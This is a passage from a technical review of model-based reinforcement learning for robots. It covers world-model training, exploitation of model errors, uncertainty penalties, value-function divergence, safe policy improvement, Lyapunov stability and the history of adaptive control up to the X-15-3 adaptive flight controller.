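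Engineers usually train a world model to predict one step ahead from real observations. In an imagined rollout, however, the model receives its own slightly wrong predictions, a kind of input it never met in training. Li and colleagues fed the predictions back in during training and penalised the errors over $N$ successive steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\alpha^k\big[L_o(o'_{t+k}, o_{t+k}) + L_c(c'_{t+k}, c_{t+k})\big]$$

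The first term compares the predicted observation $o'$ with the real one $o$. The second does the same for contacts, such as whether a foot touches the ground. The factor $\alpha$ can give later steps less weight, but the researchers left it at 1. The model works with velocities, joint angles and torques, not images. It takes the last 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds, as input and trains on predictions eight steps ahead.

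In simulated manipulation and walking tasks, this model predicted long trajectories more accurately than all its competitors, which were trained one step at a time and included a version with the same network. When Li and colleagues trained a Dreamer-style model on its own predictions, it did about as well as their own model, so the training procedure seems to matter more than the network. Training this way is slower, because the eight predictions have to run one after another.

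PPO then trained a policy from scratch on 4,096 imagined robots, in rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds. The world model had been pretrained on simulator data from policies for similar tasks. While the new policy learned, a single simulated robot with altered dynamics supplied fresh data to correct the model. Early in training, the predicted rewards were higher than the simulator's rewards because the policy was exploiting small errors in the model. The gap narrowed as training continued.

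This correction depends on the quality of the data. The researchers also tried SHAC, a method that improves the policy by differentiating through the world model. The sudden changes when a foot hits the ground made the gradients inaccurate. The robot then moved chaotically, the resulting data made the world model worse, and training collapsed.

The PPO policies transferred to two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the Unitree G1 humanoid, without further training. They followed speed commands and stayed stable after unexpected impacts. Neither SHAC nor Dreamer produced a policy that could run on the hardware. Li and colleagues also compared their method with PPO in a conventional physics simulator:

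| | Robotic World Model | PPO in a physics simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated transitions | 6 million | 250 million |
| Training time | 50 minutes (model) + 5 minutes (policy) | 10 minutes |
| Real tracking reward | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |

The world model needed about 40 times fewer transitions but more than five times as much time. The comparison also does not count the training of the policies that supplied the pretraining data, although Li and colleagues say that data from a mediocre policy would be good enough. They concede that well-tuned methods without a world model still perform better when a good simulator is available.

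None of the learning took place on the robots. Li and colleagues report that the policy often exploited minor model errors and caused collisions, on average more than 20 times during online learning. These collisions happened in simulation, where they served as useful corrections, but on hardware they could have damaged the robot. Training on hardware would also have required a recovery policy to return a large robot to its starting position after each fall. In addition, the model's fine-tuning used contact information that the robot's own sensors may not provide. This is good evidence that a policy trained with a world model can be good enough to run on hardware even when the training process is not.

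### Penalising what the model does not know

A more direct way to limit exploitation is to make uncertain predictions less attractive. MOPO, a method from 2020 for learning from a fixed dataset, subtracts a penalty from each imagined reward:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t - \lambda u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the estimated model uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example of the 1,000 plans, suppose $u$ equals each plan's standard error. With $\lambda = 1$ the planner picks one of the ten unfamiliar plans 69% of the time instead of 99%, and with $\lambda = 2$ only 16%. But if one of those ten were really the best, the robot would probably never find out.

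If the penalty were always at least as large as the error that the model can introduce into the predicted return, the penalised return would be a lower bound on the real return. A penalty based on ensemble disagreement is not guaranteed to be that large.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) added this penalty to their method in *Offline Robotic World Model*. Five output networks share one recurrent network, and $u$ is the variance of the five output networks' mean predictions. On ANYmal D data, penalty weights of 0.5 or less produced policies that scored well in imagination but collided or failed to walk when tested on the real dynamics. Weights of 2 or more made the robot stand still or barely move. A weight of 1 worked well, but the researchers acknowledge that each task may need its own setting.

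For the test on real data, ANYmal D walked inside a rectangular boundary for about an hour under an existing controller and recorded 180,000 transitions. Li and colleagues trained a policy from these data alone, without a physics simulator, and ran it on the robot. In their main text, they refer to a video of this test but give no fall rate.

A later version of the work, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, calls the method RWM-U and reports tests on a real quadruped and a real humanoid. Its policies outperformed those trained with model-free methods or with world models that lacked uncertainty estimates. When the researchers added real data to the model's training, the policies also outperformed model-free ones trained only in simulation.

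These are among the most encouraging hardware results for an uncertainty penalty. But the hour of real data came from a competent controller and contained no falls or collisions. Li and colleagues suggest that training on real data alone worked largely because of this, since the model had to be accurate only in a narrow, well-behaved region and the penalty kept the policy there. The method avoids dangerous exploration by relying on an existing controller that walks safely, but the new policy's first steps on the robot still test unchecked predictions.

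### When does disagreement miss the error?

Penalties and adaptive rollouts both rely on the uncertainty estimate rising where the model is wrong. It did in the ANYmal D data, where the disagreement grew with the prediction error over a rollout.

That model predicts joint angles and velocities directly. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement is equally informative in Dreamer-style models, which predict latent states learned from images. They trained such models on four simulated tasks, along with an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. They then ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. To measure the true error, they ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions.

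At the start of the rollouts, disagreement was higher for unfamiliar states than for familiar ones, but it quickly fell to the familiar level while the position error kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model pulls rollouts towards latent states that are common in the training data. An imagined robot that starts in a half-fallen posture might drift into a normal run within a few steps. All five networks have learned to predict normal runs, so they agree, even though the real robot would be on the floor.

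The evidence for the pull is weaker than the evidence that disagreement fades. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the rollouts, and the researchers describe it as qualitative. They also found that imagined rollouts systematically overestimated rewards. The pull could explain this, since a trained robot's most familiar states tend to be successful ones. But the policies had learned inside the same models, so they would have favoured actions whose rewards the models overestimated anyway, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

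Hansen and Wang report a more favourable result for image-based models. They tested three warning signals that need no labels or extra training:

- They decode the predicted latent state into an image, encode it again and measure how much it has changed. This is meant to catch scenes the model cannot represent, such as a new maze that it redraws with the walls of an old one.
- Their model generates each prediction in several small refinements. If the prediction is still shifting in the later ones, the action may be giving the model little guidance.
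- They generate the same prediction from different random starting points and measure the spread. A wide spread suggests that the rollout may soon depart from reality, as when a ball in the video game Pong jumps back into play after a point.

All three signals rise with the amount of motion in the scene, so the researchers divided them by it. Each signal then had a rank correlation with rollout quality of about 0.8 in absolute value, across about 9,000 test sequences of 24 frames.

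This result conflicts with *Biased Dreams* less than it seems to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Hansen and Wang compared sequences from 200 tasks, so a high correlation shows that the signals can be used to distinguish well-predicted sequences from badly predicted ones. Berger and colleagues followed the signal within each rollout and found that it faded. An uncertainty estimate may therefore work well for choosing where to start a rollout but poorly for deciding when to stop it. Both studies were done in simulation and used different kinds of model, so this explanation needs a direct test.

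Disagreement can also fail to reveal a change in the world. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that enters a slippery zone and travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement stayed low because the networks had all learned from the same data, which included no slippery ground. Their safety filter therefore responds to the observed gap between prediction and reality.

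### Collecting the missing data

A penalty keeps the robot away from situations the model predicts poorly, whereas new data can improve those predictions. Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes mainly from poor data coverage. In their training data, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the images and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Sampling every task equally often during additional training reduced all three warning signals and made the model respond more to actions. It also improved predictions by 0.88 decibels on average, without additional resources.

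For tasks outside the training data, Hansen and Wang used the first warning signal as a curiosity reward. The software simulates many possible trajectories and executes the one whose predictions look least reliable, planning again after 16 steps. Fifty such trajectories per task raised the control score from 0.276 to 0.325. Hansen and Wang describe this as about 90% of the score with expert or human data, which was 0.362. The increase closes a little over half of the gap between 0.276 and 0.362.

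Coverage is probably only part of the explanation, because the training procedure matters too. Robotic World Model became much more accurate when it was trained to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions instead of one step at a time. Hansen and Wang also leave open whether their findings apply to larger models or to real robots with noisy sensors.

Another approach repairs predictions as the model makes them. *MEND* (2026) divides the latent state into patches, finds the suspicious ones and moves only those towards valid latent states. It can also save the flagged predictions for later training. The repair is risky because, as *Biased Dreams* shows, a prediction can become more familiar without becoming more accurate.

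A more serious problem with targeted collection on hardware is that it deliberately sends the robot into the situations its model predicts worst, where the model is also least able to predict a fall or a collision. In Hansen and Wang's simulators, these accidents did no physical damage.

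## Why does training diverge or forget?

Training can fail even when better data has improved the world model, because the value function learns from its own estimates. This method, called bootstrapping, sets the target for each state to the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The robot can then learn from every step without waiting for the episode to end, but any error in the next state's estimate passes into the current state's.

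### When an estimate feeds on itself

Suppose a robot goes from state A to state B, and the episode then ends. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The value function has a single adjustable weight $w$ and estimates $w$ for A and $2w$ for B. The replay buffer contains the step from A to B but not the step after it, so training updates the estimate only at A:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = w\,[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)]$$

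With a step size of $\alpha = 0.1$ and a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, every update multiplies $w$ by 1.098. After 100 updates, $w$ has grown about 11,000-fold, so an initial estimate of 0.01 becomes about 115. Each update raises the estimate for A, but it raises the target by almost twice as much because both states share the weight.

The weight $w$ grows only when training combines bootstrapping, a shared weight and data that don't match what the policy does. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the real return of zero, and each update would shrink $w$ by 10%. If each state had its own weight, the estimate for A would settle at 0.99 times the estimate for B, which is wrong but finite. If the data came from running the policy, every step from A to B would be followed by a step from B to the end of the episode. An update at B has a target of zero and multiplies $w$ by 0.6, so $w$ shrinks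 towards zero with one update at B for every five at A, but still grows with one for every six.

A learning robot usually meets all three conditions. Its value function is a neural network, in which all states share weights, and it reuses data from older policies because real movements are expensive. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, analyse the case where the value is a weighted sum of fixed features. Whether the updates settle depends on a matrix that they split into two parts:

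$$\sum_i D_i(I - \gamma P\Pi) = \sum_i D_i(I - \gamma P\Pi_i) + \gamma\sum_i D_i P(\Pi_i - \Pi)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the current policy, $\Pi_i$ is one of the older policies that collected the data, $D_i$ records how often that older policy took each action in each state, and $P$ contains the transition probabilities. If the whole matrix is positive definite, the updates move the weights towards a fixed point. The last sum is zero when the old policies match the current one. Otherwise it can make training unstable, especially if the current policy prefers actions that the old ones rarely took. In a deep network the features also change during training, so we can use this analysis to understand why training can diverge, but not to predict when it will for a particular robot.

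### Many updates from few real steps

The replay buffer records what the robot did in each state, but the target uses the action that the current policy would choose in the next state. The robot may never have tried that action there. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. This is the same selection effect as in model exploitation, and it can occur without a world model.

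A common remedy is to train two value networks and use the lower of their estimates. If their errors were independent and Gaussian, the lower estimate would on average be 0.56 standard deviations too low, which is usually less harmful than an estimate that is too high. Using the lower estimate doesn't help if both networks make the same error.

The problem gets worse when engineers try to make a robot learn more from each real movement by raising the update-to-data ratio, the number of training updates per real step. Voelcker and colleagues tested the ratio's effect on a simulated dog that learned to walk with TD3, a standard method without a world model. They used two value networks and a design meant to prevent divergence. To check the value function, they set aside 5% of the transitions, returned the simulator to those states and tried the current policy's own actions.

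The value function's error was larger on held-out transitions than on the training data, and larger still on the policy's own actions. Overestimation increased as the researchers raised the ratio from 1 to 8 and then 16. New data kept the values from diverging completely, but the effects of severe early overestimation took a long time to fade.

Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. A high update ratio makes this worse because the network has to fit a long series of slightly different targets. Engineers often respond by resetting the networks to random weights at intervals and retraining them from the replay buffer. This works well in simulators, but a freshly reset policy moves a real arm almost at random, which Voelcker and colleagues warn can be costly or unsafe. Engineers could keep the arm still until the new network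 has trained on stored data, but the retrained policy's first movements would still be untested. Resets also require a buffer large enough to keep all the old data.

### Can model data steady the value function?

Voelcker and colleagues' method, MAD-TD, uses a world model to supply the missing actions. It replaces 5% of the real transitions in each training batch with imagined ones. Each imagined transition starts in a real state from the buffer, uses the action the current policy would choose, and lasts only one step. The other 95% of the batch is real data, which limits the damage from model errors.

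The world model could be wrong about those actions too. Voelcker and colleagues argue that its errors should do less harm because the policy searches directly for errors in the value function, while the model's errors don't depend on that search. This is plausible for single steps, but a policy can still learn to exploit the model, as it did in Robotic World Model.

The researchers tested the method on simulated dogs and humanoids from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of control tasks, with ten random seeds per task. As the update ratio rose, performance on the dog tasks stagnated or fell without model data but improved or held steady with it. The initial overestimation also disappeared with model data. When the imagined transitions used random actions instead of the policy's own, performance dropped almost to the level without model data. This is good evidence that the choice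 of actions matters more than the amount of data.

Resets barely improved MAD-TD, while BRO, a competing method for high update ratios, performed poorly without them. Much of the problem that resets fix on these tasks therefore seems to come from wrong value estimates for untried actions. MAD-TD also lost less reward over all of training than BRO did with resets. That makes it attractive for a robot that works while it learns, but the experiments did not measure falls or collisions.

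*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) found that model-generated data can also ruin training. MBPO, the method with short branched rollouts, outperformed SAC, the model-free method it builds on, on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, another simulated benchmark. But on six of 15 Control Suite tasks, MBPO never improved on a random policy, although SAC learned the same tasks with the same settings. Aligned Latent Models, another method that trains its policy on imagined data, failed on the same six.

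The paper reports harm on most of the Control Suite tasks in its abstract but on all 15 in its conclusion. "Most" is the safer reading, because the main text mentions tasks where MBPO learned as efficiently as SAC.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then tested several explanations:

- **Model error.** On the Gym tasks, the model's error settled well below 25% of the size of the correct prediction. On the six failed tasks it stayed above 25%, and on the hopper tasks, where a one-legged robot has to stand or hop, it exceeded 100%.
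- **A perfect model.** When the simulator itself supplied the one-step predictions, MBPO could learn tasks on which it had failed before. But on four of the six tasks in this test, it still didn't learn more efficiently than SAC.
- **Bounded values.** Layer normalization, which limits how far a network's outputs can run away, reduced the divergence of the value function. MBPO still did not consistently beat SAC.
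- **Loss of plasticity.** Resetting the world model made no difference. Resetting the policy and value networks every 20,000 steps rescued MBPO on two tasks with a four-legged robot and helped on one humanoid task. SAC improved with resets too, and with them it beat MBPO on most tasks.

Both papers used the Control Suite, so the benchmark alone can't explain why their results differ. The methods themselves differ in several ways:

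| | MAD-TD | MBPO |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined share of each batch | 5% | Up to 95% |
| The model predicts | Next latent state and reward | Next observation and reward |
| Updates per real step | 8 | 20 |

The share of imagined data may be one cause, since returns fell as Barkley and Fridovich-Keil increased it. But on one humanoid task even a minimal amount severely harmed MBPO, whereas 5% helped MAD-TD on humanoids. The quality of the model probably matters too. MAD-TD got steadily worse as its model got smaller, though even a small model gave some benefit. Nobody has yet swapped one component at a time between the two methods, which would show which components explain the different results.

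Engineers should compare, on their own task, any method that uses imagined data with the same method without it. Success on a similar-looking benchmark is weak evidence, since the two benchmarks here even use the same physics engine.

### How DreamerV3 keeps its updates in bounds

Dreamer trains its policy entirely on imagined rollouts. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil acknowledge that its third version, DreamerV3, learns very efficiently on the Control Suite. This may be partly because the current policy generates the rollouts, so the value function trains on the actions that policy takes, at least as far as the model predicts their results correctly.

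DreamerV3 also has a set of stabilisers, which let Hafner and colleagues use the same settings for very different tasks. Several of them deal with the size of numbers. One robot's sensors may report values around 0.01 and another's values around 1,000, and a network that learns well from one can make huge, destructive updates on the other. DreamerV3 compresses such values with

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\ln(|x| + 1),$$

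which turns 1,000 into 6.9 and leaves values near zero almost unchanged.

| Stabiliser | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Symlog compression of sensor values | Large readings dominate the training of the world model |
| Rewards and values predicted as probabilities over fixed bins | One rare, very large return causes a very large update |
| Reward and value outputs that start at zero | Random initial weights invent rewards that the policy then pursues |
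| A penalty for moving away from a slowly changing copy of the value network | The value network chases its own latest estimates |
| Different weights for the dynamics and representation losses | The encoder discards information to make its code predictable |
| No further training on either of those losses once it is small | The model keeps simplifying its code when prediction is already good |
| A 1% share of uniform randomness in each code distribution | A probability near zero makes the loss explode |
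| Returns divided by their typical range, but never scaled up | Large rewards drown out exploration, or tiny ones amplify noise |

The 1% uniform share limits the KL divergence, which contains the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. That logarithm grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero. If a code has 32 possible values, the uniform share keeps every probability above 0.0003, so the divergence for that code cannot exceed about 8.1.

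Without scaling, returns in the thousands would make the entropy bonus in the policy loss negligible, and the policy would stop exploring. DreamerV3 divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, which puts tasks on a similar scale. But if the robot has found no reward yet, that range is almost zero, and dividing by it would turn small errors in the value function into strong training signals, so DreamerV3 never divides by less than 1.

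These measures limit how much damage an update can do, but they don't make the estimates correct or guarantee a good policy. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) lists published results for 13 walking and balancing tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark with a simulated humanoid. DreamerV3 scored below TD-MPC2 on all 13 tasks and did not reach the benchmark's reference score on any of them.

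### The planner and the policy drift apart

TD-MPC2 also has a mismatch between data and policy. The planner chooses the robot's actions, so the replay buffer records what the planner does, but the value function estimates how well the learned policy would do. If the policy would choose a bad action that the planner never takes, the buffer contains no data that would lower that action's estimated value.

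*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how wrong TD-MPC2's value estimates become. It compared them with the average return over 100 episodes in which the simulated robot followed the learned policy without planning.

| Task | Dimensions of the action | Error in the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
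| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

Four tasks are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern makes sense because a robot with more joints has far more combinations of movements it hasn't tried.

Planning partly hides errors in the value function, because the value function enters a plan's score only at the end. Under the bounds that Lin and colleagues use, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a perfect model and a perfect planner, a robot that looks one step ahead can fall short of the best possible return by up to 198 times the largest value error. With three steps, the limit drops to about 65 times. This helps explain why TD-MPC2 can control a robot well with poor value estimates, but an error of 2,159% is too large for a few steps of planning to compensate for.

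Planning may also delay the correction of value errors. In a toy example from the paper, a robot can end up in a good state or in a bad one whose value is overestimated. From one starting point, a single step of planning reveals the good state, so the robot goes there and the overestimate remains. When the robot later starts from the other side, the overestimate leads it to the bad state. A policy without planning would have gone there at once and corrected the error. Correcting the error early is better for learning, but on a physical robot it might involve a fall.

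As a remedy, Lin and colleagues keep the policy close to the planner. Their policy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta \log \mu(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the planner drew its action and $\beta$ sets the strength of the constraint. (In this formula $\alpha$ weights the entropy bonus and is not a step size.) The last term penalises actions that the planner would have been unlikely to take. The change adds fewer than ten lines of code to TD-MPC2 and no extra computation.

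Lin and colleagues tested it on 21 simulated tasks. Value errors shrank substantially, and average performance more than doubled on the humanoid tasks but rose only slightly on the seven Control Suite tasks. A version whose policy only imitated the planner, without trying to maximise value, did almost as well on the two tasks where they tried it. Staying close to known actions therefore seems to matter more than the exact form of the constraint. They also observed that their robot moved more cautiously than TD-MPC2, which tended towards exaggerated motion, but they did not measure safety.

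Boyalakuntla and colleagues argue that aligning the policy is only part of the solution. Their method, PL-MPC, keeps the constraint and changes three other things:

- The value function learns from up to three observed rewards before it relies on its own estimate.
- The planner lowers the value at the end of a plan when several value networks disagree about it.
- The policy imitates the planner's actions more strongly if they come from an episode with a high return.

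PL-MPC improved the average score on eight of the 13 humanoid tasks and lowered it on five. On the harder of two balancing tasks, the score rose from 98 to 387, but the standard deviation across random seeds was 255, so some runs barely benefited. On a hurdle task, the score rose from 199 to 466, but removing the multi-step rewards raised it further, to 530. Postponing the weighted imitation helped on some tasks but hurt performance on the hurdle task. A method this sensitive to the task and the random seed would be hard to rely on for a robot that can be trained only once.

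PL-MPC also ran on a physical KUKA arm, which had to place a wrench over a nut. It succeeded in 23 of 31 trials with the size of nut used in training, against 19 of 31 for the method of Lin and colleagues, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Both policies learned entirely in a simulator and were not updated on the arm, so the trials show that a policy trained this way can work on hardware, but they don't test whether training is stable there.

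### What an update can erase

Even if the value function behaves well, a robot that keeps learning changes its own training data, because each new policy collects the next dataset. A bad round of data collection can make the model worse, as happened with SHAC in the Robotic World Model experiments. Wang and colleagues treat feedback and updating as a separate stage where world models can fail, because errors can persist through updates.

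A robot can also forget a task it has mastered. Suppose the UR5 masters handling balls and then works only with boxes. At two actions a second, a buffer of 100,000 steps holds about 14 hours of experience, so after two working days it contains no data on balls. Further training adjusts the shared weights to suit boxes, with no penalty for getting worse at balls. A larger buffer keeps the ball data for longer, but if only 1% of the stored steps involve balls, random sampling gives them only 1% of the training.

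Freezing parts of the network, as Levy and colleagues did, protects what those parts have learned, but later data can't correct them.

An update can also invalidate an earlier safety check. Engineers may have tested the arm thoroughly on one route between the bins. After the update it takes a slightly faster route that passes closer to a colleague, and the old test did not cover that route. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a similar problem with a warehouse delivery robot trained mainly in one corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, because the data contain no forklifts there. Delgrange concludes that training first and verifying afterwards is a brittle approach for robots that keep adapting.

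### Deep SPI and the limits of small updates

One way to avoid such regressions is to allow only small changes to the policy. Safe policy improvement methods aim to ensure that each new policy is not substantially worse than the one before. The classical methods need a fixed dataset with good coverage of every state and action, which is impossible with camera images. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the idea to policies that learn online together with a world model.

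Updates that rely on a latent state that no longer distinguishes enough situations are a particular concern. In the paper's example, the robot usually reaches situation X but occasionally, with probability $\varepsilon$, reaches situation Y. The encoder has merged the two into one latent state because the old policy acts the same way in both and earns about the same reward. Exploration then reveals an action that earns 2 points in X. The same action loses $2/\varepsilon$ points in Y, but the robot has hardly ever tried it there. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a new policy that takes this action in both situations gains 2 points 90% of the time and loses 20 points 10% of the time, for an average loss of 0.2. For a robot arm, X might be an empty bin and Y a bin with someone's hand in it.

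Deep SPI limits how much the probability of any action may change in one update:

$$2 - C \le \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} \le C, \qquad 1 < C < 2$$

Delgrange and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, repeatedly choosing the best policy within this limit improves the return at every round and eventually reaches the optimum. The proof assumes exact knowledge of how good each action is and an initial policy that tries every action.

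For learned world models they prove a weaker result. If the encoder stays fixed during the update, the real improvement is at least the improvement predicted by the model minus an error term $\zeta$:

$$\zeta = N\left(\frac{L_R}{\gamma} + K_V L_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/D - \gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

$N$ is the average episode length, and $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and transitions on the old policy's data. $K_V$ measures how sharply values can change between nearby latent states, and $D$ is the largest ratio between new and old action probabilities. The theorem also requires the latent dynamics to be smooth enough and $D$ to stay below $1/\gamma$. The theorem's main strength is that engineers can estimate $L_R$ and $L_P$ from data they already have.

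These conditions are strict, though. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no action may become more than about 1% more likely in one update. If episodes last 100 steps and $D$ is 1.005, $\zeta$ is almost 30,000 times the weighted model error in the first bracket. To guarantee the predicted improvement to within one point of return, that error would have to be below about 0.00003 per step.

The practical algorithm, Deep SPI, is looser because it modifies PPO, which removes the incentive for large policy changes but does not strictly prevent them. PPO commonly allows changes of 10 or 20% before removing that incentive. Deep SPI subtracts the model's prediction errors from the estimated advantage of each action before applying PPO's limit, so training the encoder to predict better can't easily push the policy far from the previous one.

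Delgrange and colleagues first tested this in a small maze built like the example with X and Y. PPO merged the two critical cells into one latent state and achieved a return of about 4.8, while Deep SPI kept them apart and achieved about 8. They then trained agents on 57 Atari games, made less predictable by repeating the previous action with probability 0.3. Deep SPI matched or exceeded both PPO and a version of PPO that had the same prediction losses but no limit on their effect. It also predicted transitions more accurately. In these tests the policy learned from real game steps. A variant that trained on imagined trajectories learned useful behaviour in several games, but the other methods had higher median scores.

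All of these experiments measured return and prediction error. "Safe" in the name means that the return should not get much worse, so an update that raised both the return and the number of injuries would count as an improvement unless the reward accounted for injuries. Even if it did, the guarantee would cover only the average return.

Limiting how much the policy changes could in principle extend an earlier safety test to the next policy. Suppose the arm completes 1,000 episodes without an accident, which puts the accident probability below about 0.3% per episode with 95% confidence. If an update makes no action more than $C$ times as likely, it makes any sequence of $T$ steps at most $C^T$ times as likely. With $C = 1.01$ and 100 steps, the upper bound on accident probability rises to about 0.8% after one update and 2.2% after two. After six it exceeds 100%, so the earlier test no longer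 limits the estimated risk. With $C = 1.1$, this happens after a single update.

Delgrange proposes to make verification part of the learning loop instead. A verifier would track how close the current policy is to violating its specification, and reject the update or request more data if it gets too close. Delgrange reports no experiments, and notes that existing methods for verifying during learning need an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, need fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large problems.

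## When can a learning robot's motion be proved stable?

For small systems with a well-understood structure, engineers can prove that a robot's motion stays stable while it learns. Their main tool is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a valley. If every step lowers this number, the robot ends up at the target.

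Control theory usually writes $x$ for the state and $u$ for the action. Let $f(x,u)$ be the next state, $\pi$ the policy, $v$ the Lyapunov function and $x = 0$ the target. Suppose the motion has no sudden jumps and

$$v(f(x,\pi(x))) < v(x) \quad \text{for every } x \ne 0 \text{ with } v(x) \le c.$$

The states with $v(x) \le c$ then form a region of attraction, so a robot that starts there never leaves and converges to the target. This test proves that the motion is stable, but not that it is safe. To apply it, engineers only have to check single steps, not whole trajectories.

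### An example with one unknown number

Suppose a robot's distance from its target changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -k x_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_{t+1} = (a-k)\,x_t.$$

Without control, the error is multiplied by $a$ at each step. At $a = 1.2$ it grows by 20% per step, much as the tilt of a pole grows once it starts to tip. The gain $k$ sets how strongly the robot corrects. Every step reduces $v(x) = x^2$ exactly when $|a-k| < 1$. The region of attraction then includes every state, but only because the example ignores the motor's limits. If $a = 1.2$ and the motor can supply at most $u = 1$, no policy can bring the robot back from beyond $x = 5$.

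The engineers don't need to know $a$ exactly. If it lies between 1.0 and 1.6, a gain of $k = 1.3$ is stable for every possible value, and each step leaves at most 30% of the error. But if $a$ may lie anywhere from 0 to 2.4, no single gain works, because the gain must be below 1 when $a = 0$ and above 1.4 when $a = 2.4$. The robot has to learn more about $a$ before anyone can prove that a fixed gain is stable.

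If a disturbance $w_t$ of up to 0.1 is added at each step, such as a draught or vibration, the robot can estimate $a$ from one step as $(x_{t+1} - u_t)/x_t$, with an error of at most $0.1/|x_t|$. A measurement at $x = 1$ gives $a$ to within 0.1, which is easily enough to choose a gain. A measurement at $x = 0.1$ gives $a$ only to within 1.0. If that estimate is 1.2, $a$ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2, and no gain can be proved to keep the robot stable.

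Good control keeps the robot close to the target, where measurements are least informative. With $k = 1.3$ and $a$ between 1.0 and 1.6, the disturbed robot satisfies

$$|x_t| \le 0.3^t\,|x_0| + 0.143.$$

The effect of the starting position fades, and the robot stays within about 0.14 of its target. This is an example of input-to-state stability, in which bounded disturbances cause only bounded errors. But this close to the target, a single step can determine $a$ only to within 0.7 at best, so a well-stabilised robot produces little information for learning. Averaging over many steps helps if the disturbances are random and independent, but not if they depend on the robot's position, as the pull of a cable does.

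### What adaptive control found out

Control engineers faced this problem long before robots had world models. Adaptive controllers, which adjust their parameters while they run, date from the 1950s, when aircraft began to fly over such a wide range of speeds and altitudes that fixed settings no longer worked for a whole flight. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes dual control, which Alexander Feldbaum proposed in 1960. A controller for an uncertain system has to probe the system to learn about it and be cautious to keep it stable, and too much of either harms the other.

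Sometimes a robot learns nothing from more data of the same kind. Suppose the motor's strength $b$ is also unknown, so that $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t$. With $k = 1.3$, a robot with $a = 1.3$ and $b = 1$ behaves exactly like one with $a = 2.6$ and $b = 2$, because both return to the target in one step. No amount of data collected with this gain can distinguish them. If an engineer then lowers the gain to 0.5 for gentler movement, the first robot remains stable, but the second robot's error grows by a factor of 1.6 at every step.

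The data must therefore contain enough variety to separate the unknowns, a condition called persistent excitation. For a linear system with one state and one action, Schoellig and colleagues' version requires that the recorded actions are not just a fixed multiple of the recorded states. In the example, adding small random amounts to the action would be enough. They note that safety constraints may rule out the necessary movements on a real robot.

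Early adaptive controllers could also become unstable through their own adjustments. The MIT rule of 1958 changed each parameter in the direction that reduced the tracking error, and it could fail when there was a lag between measuring the error and correcting it. Engineers then derived new rules from Lyapunov functions, which guaranteed stability if the only unknowns were the model's parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite 1982 work by Rohrs and colleagues to show that bounded disturbances, or dynamics left out of the model, could still destabilise these controllers.

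A short delay shows how serious an omission can be. Suppose the motor in the first example applies each correction one step late:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t - k x_{t-1}$$

With the delay, the gain $k = 1.3$, which was provably stable for every $a$ between 1.0 and 1.6, is unstable across that whole range. The robot swings back and forth, and the swings grow by about 14% per step. A gain of 0.8 would have been stable for the whole range with or without the delay, although when there is no delay the robot could take longer to settle than with a gain of 1.3. The original proof was correct, but it covered uncertainty only about $a$, not about the form of the equation.

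Researchers responded in the 1980s by using more varied commands or by changing the adaptation rules to limit how far the parameters could drift. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare the second approach to regularisation in machine learning, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely. These remedies made adaptive control more robust, but they still rely on assumptions about how large the disturbances and omitted dynamics can be.

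### The X-15-3 crash

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew nearly 200 times between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces worked well in dense air but had almost no effect at the edge of space. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, therefore had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised its gain until the aircraft was on the verge of oscillating, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small.

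The system flew 65 times. It gave the pilot a nearly constant response at very different speeds and altitudes, and its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data. But it sometimes raised the gain above the critical level. Combined with mechanical nonlinearities and saturated electronics, this caused diverging motion. Ground tests had also shown more slack in the X-15's control linkages than in those of the aircraft used in earlier trials.

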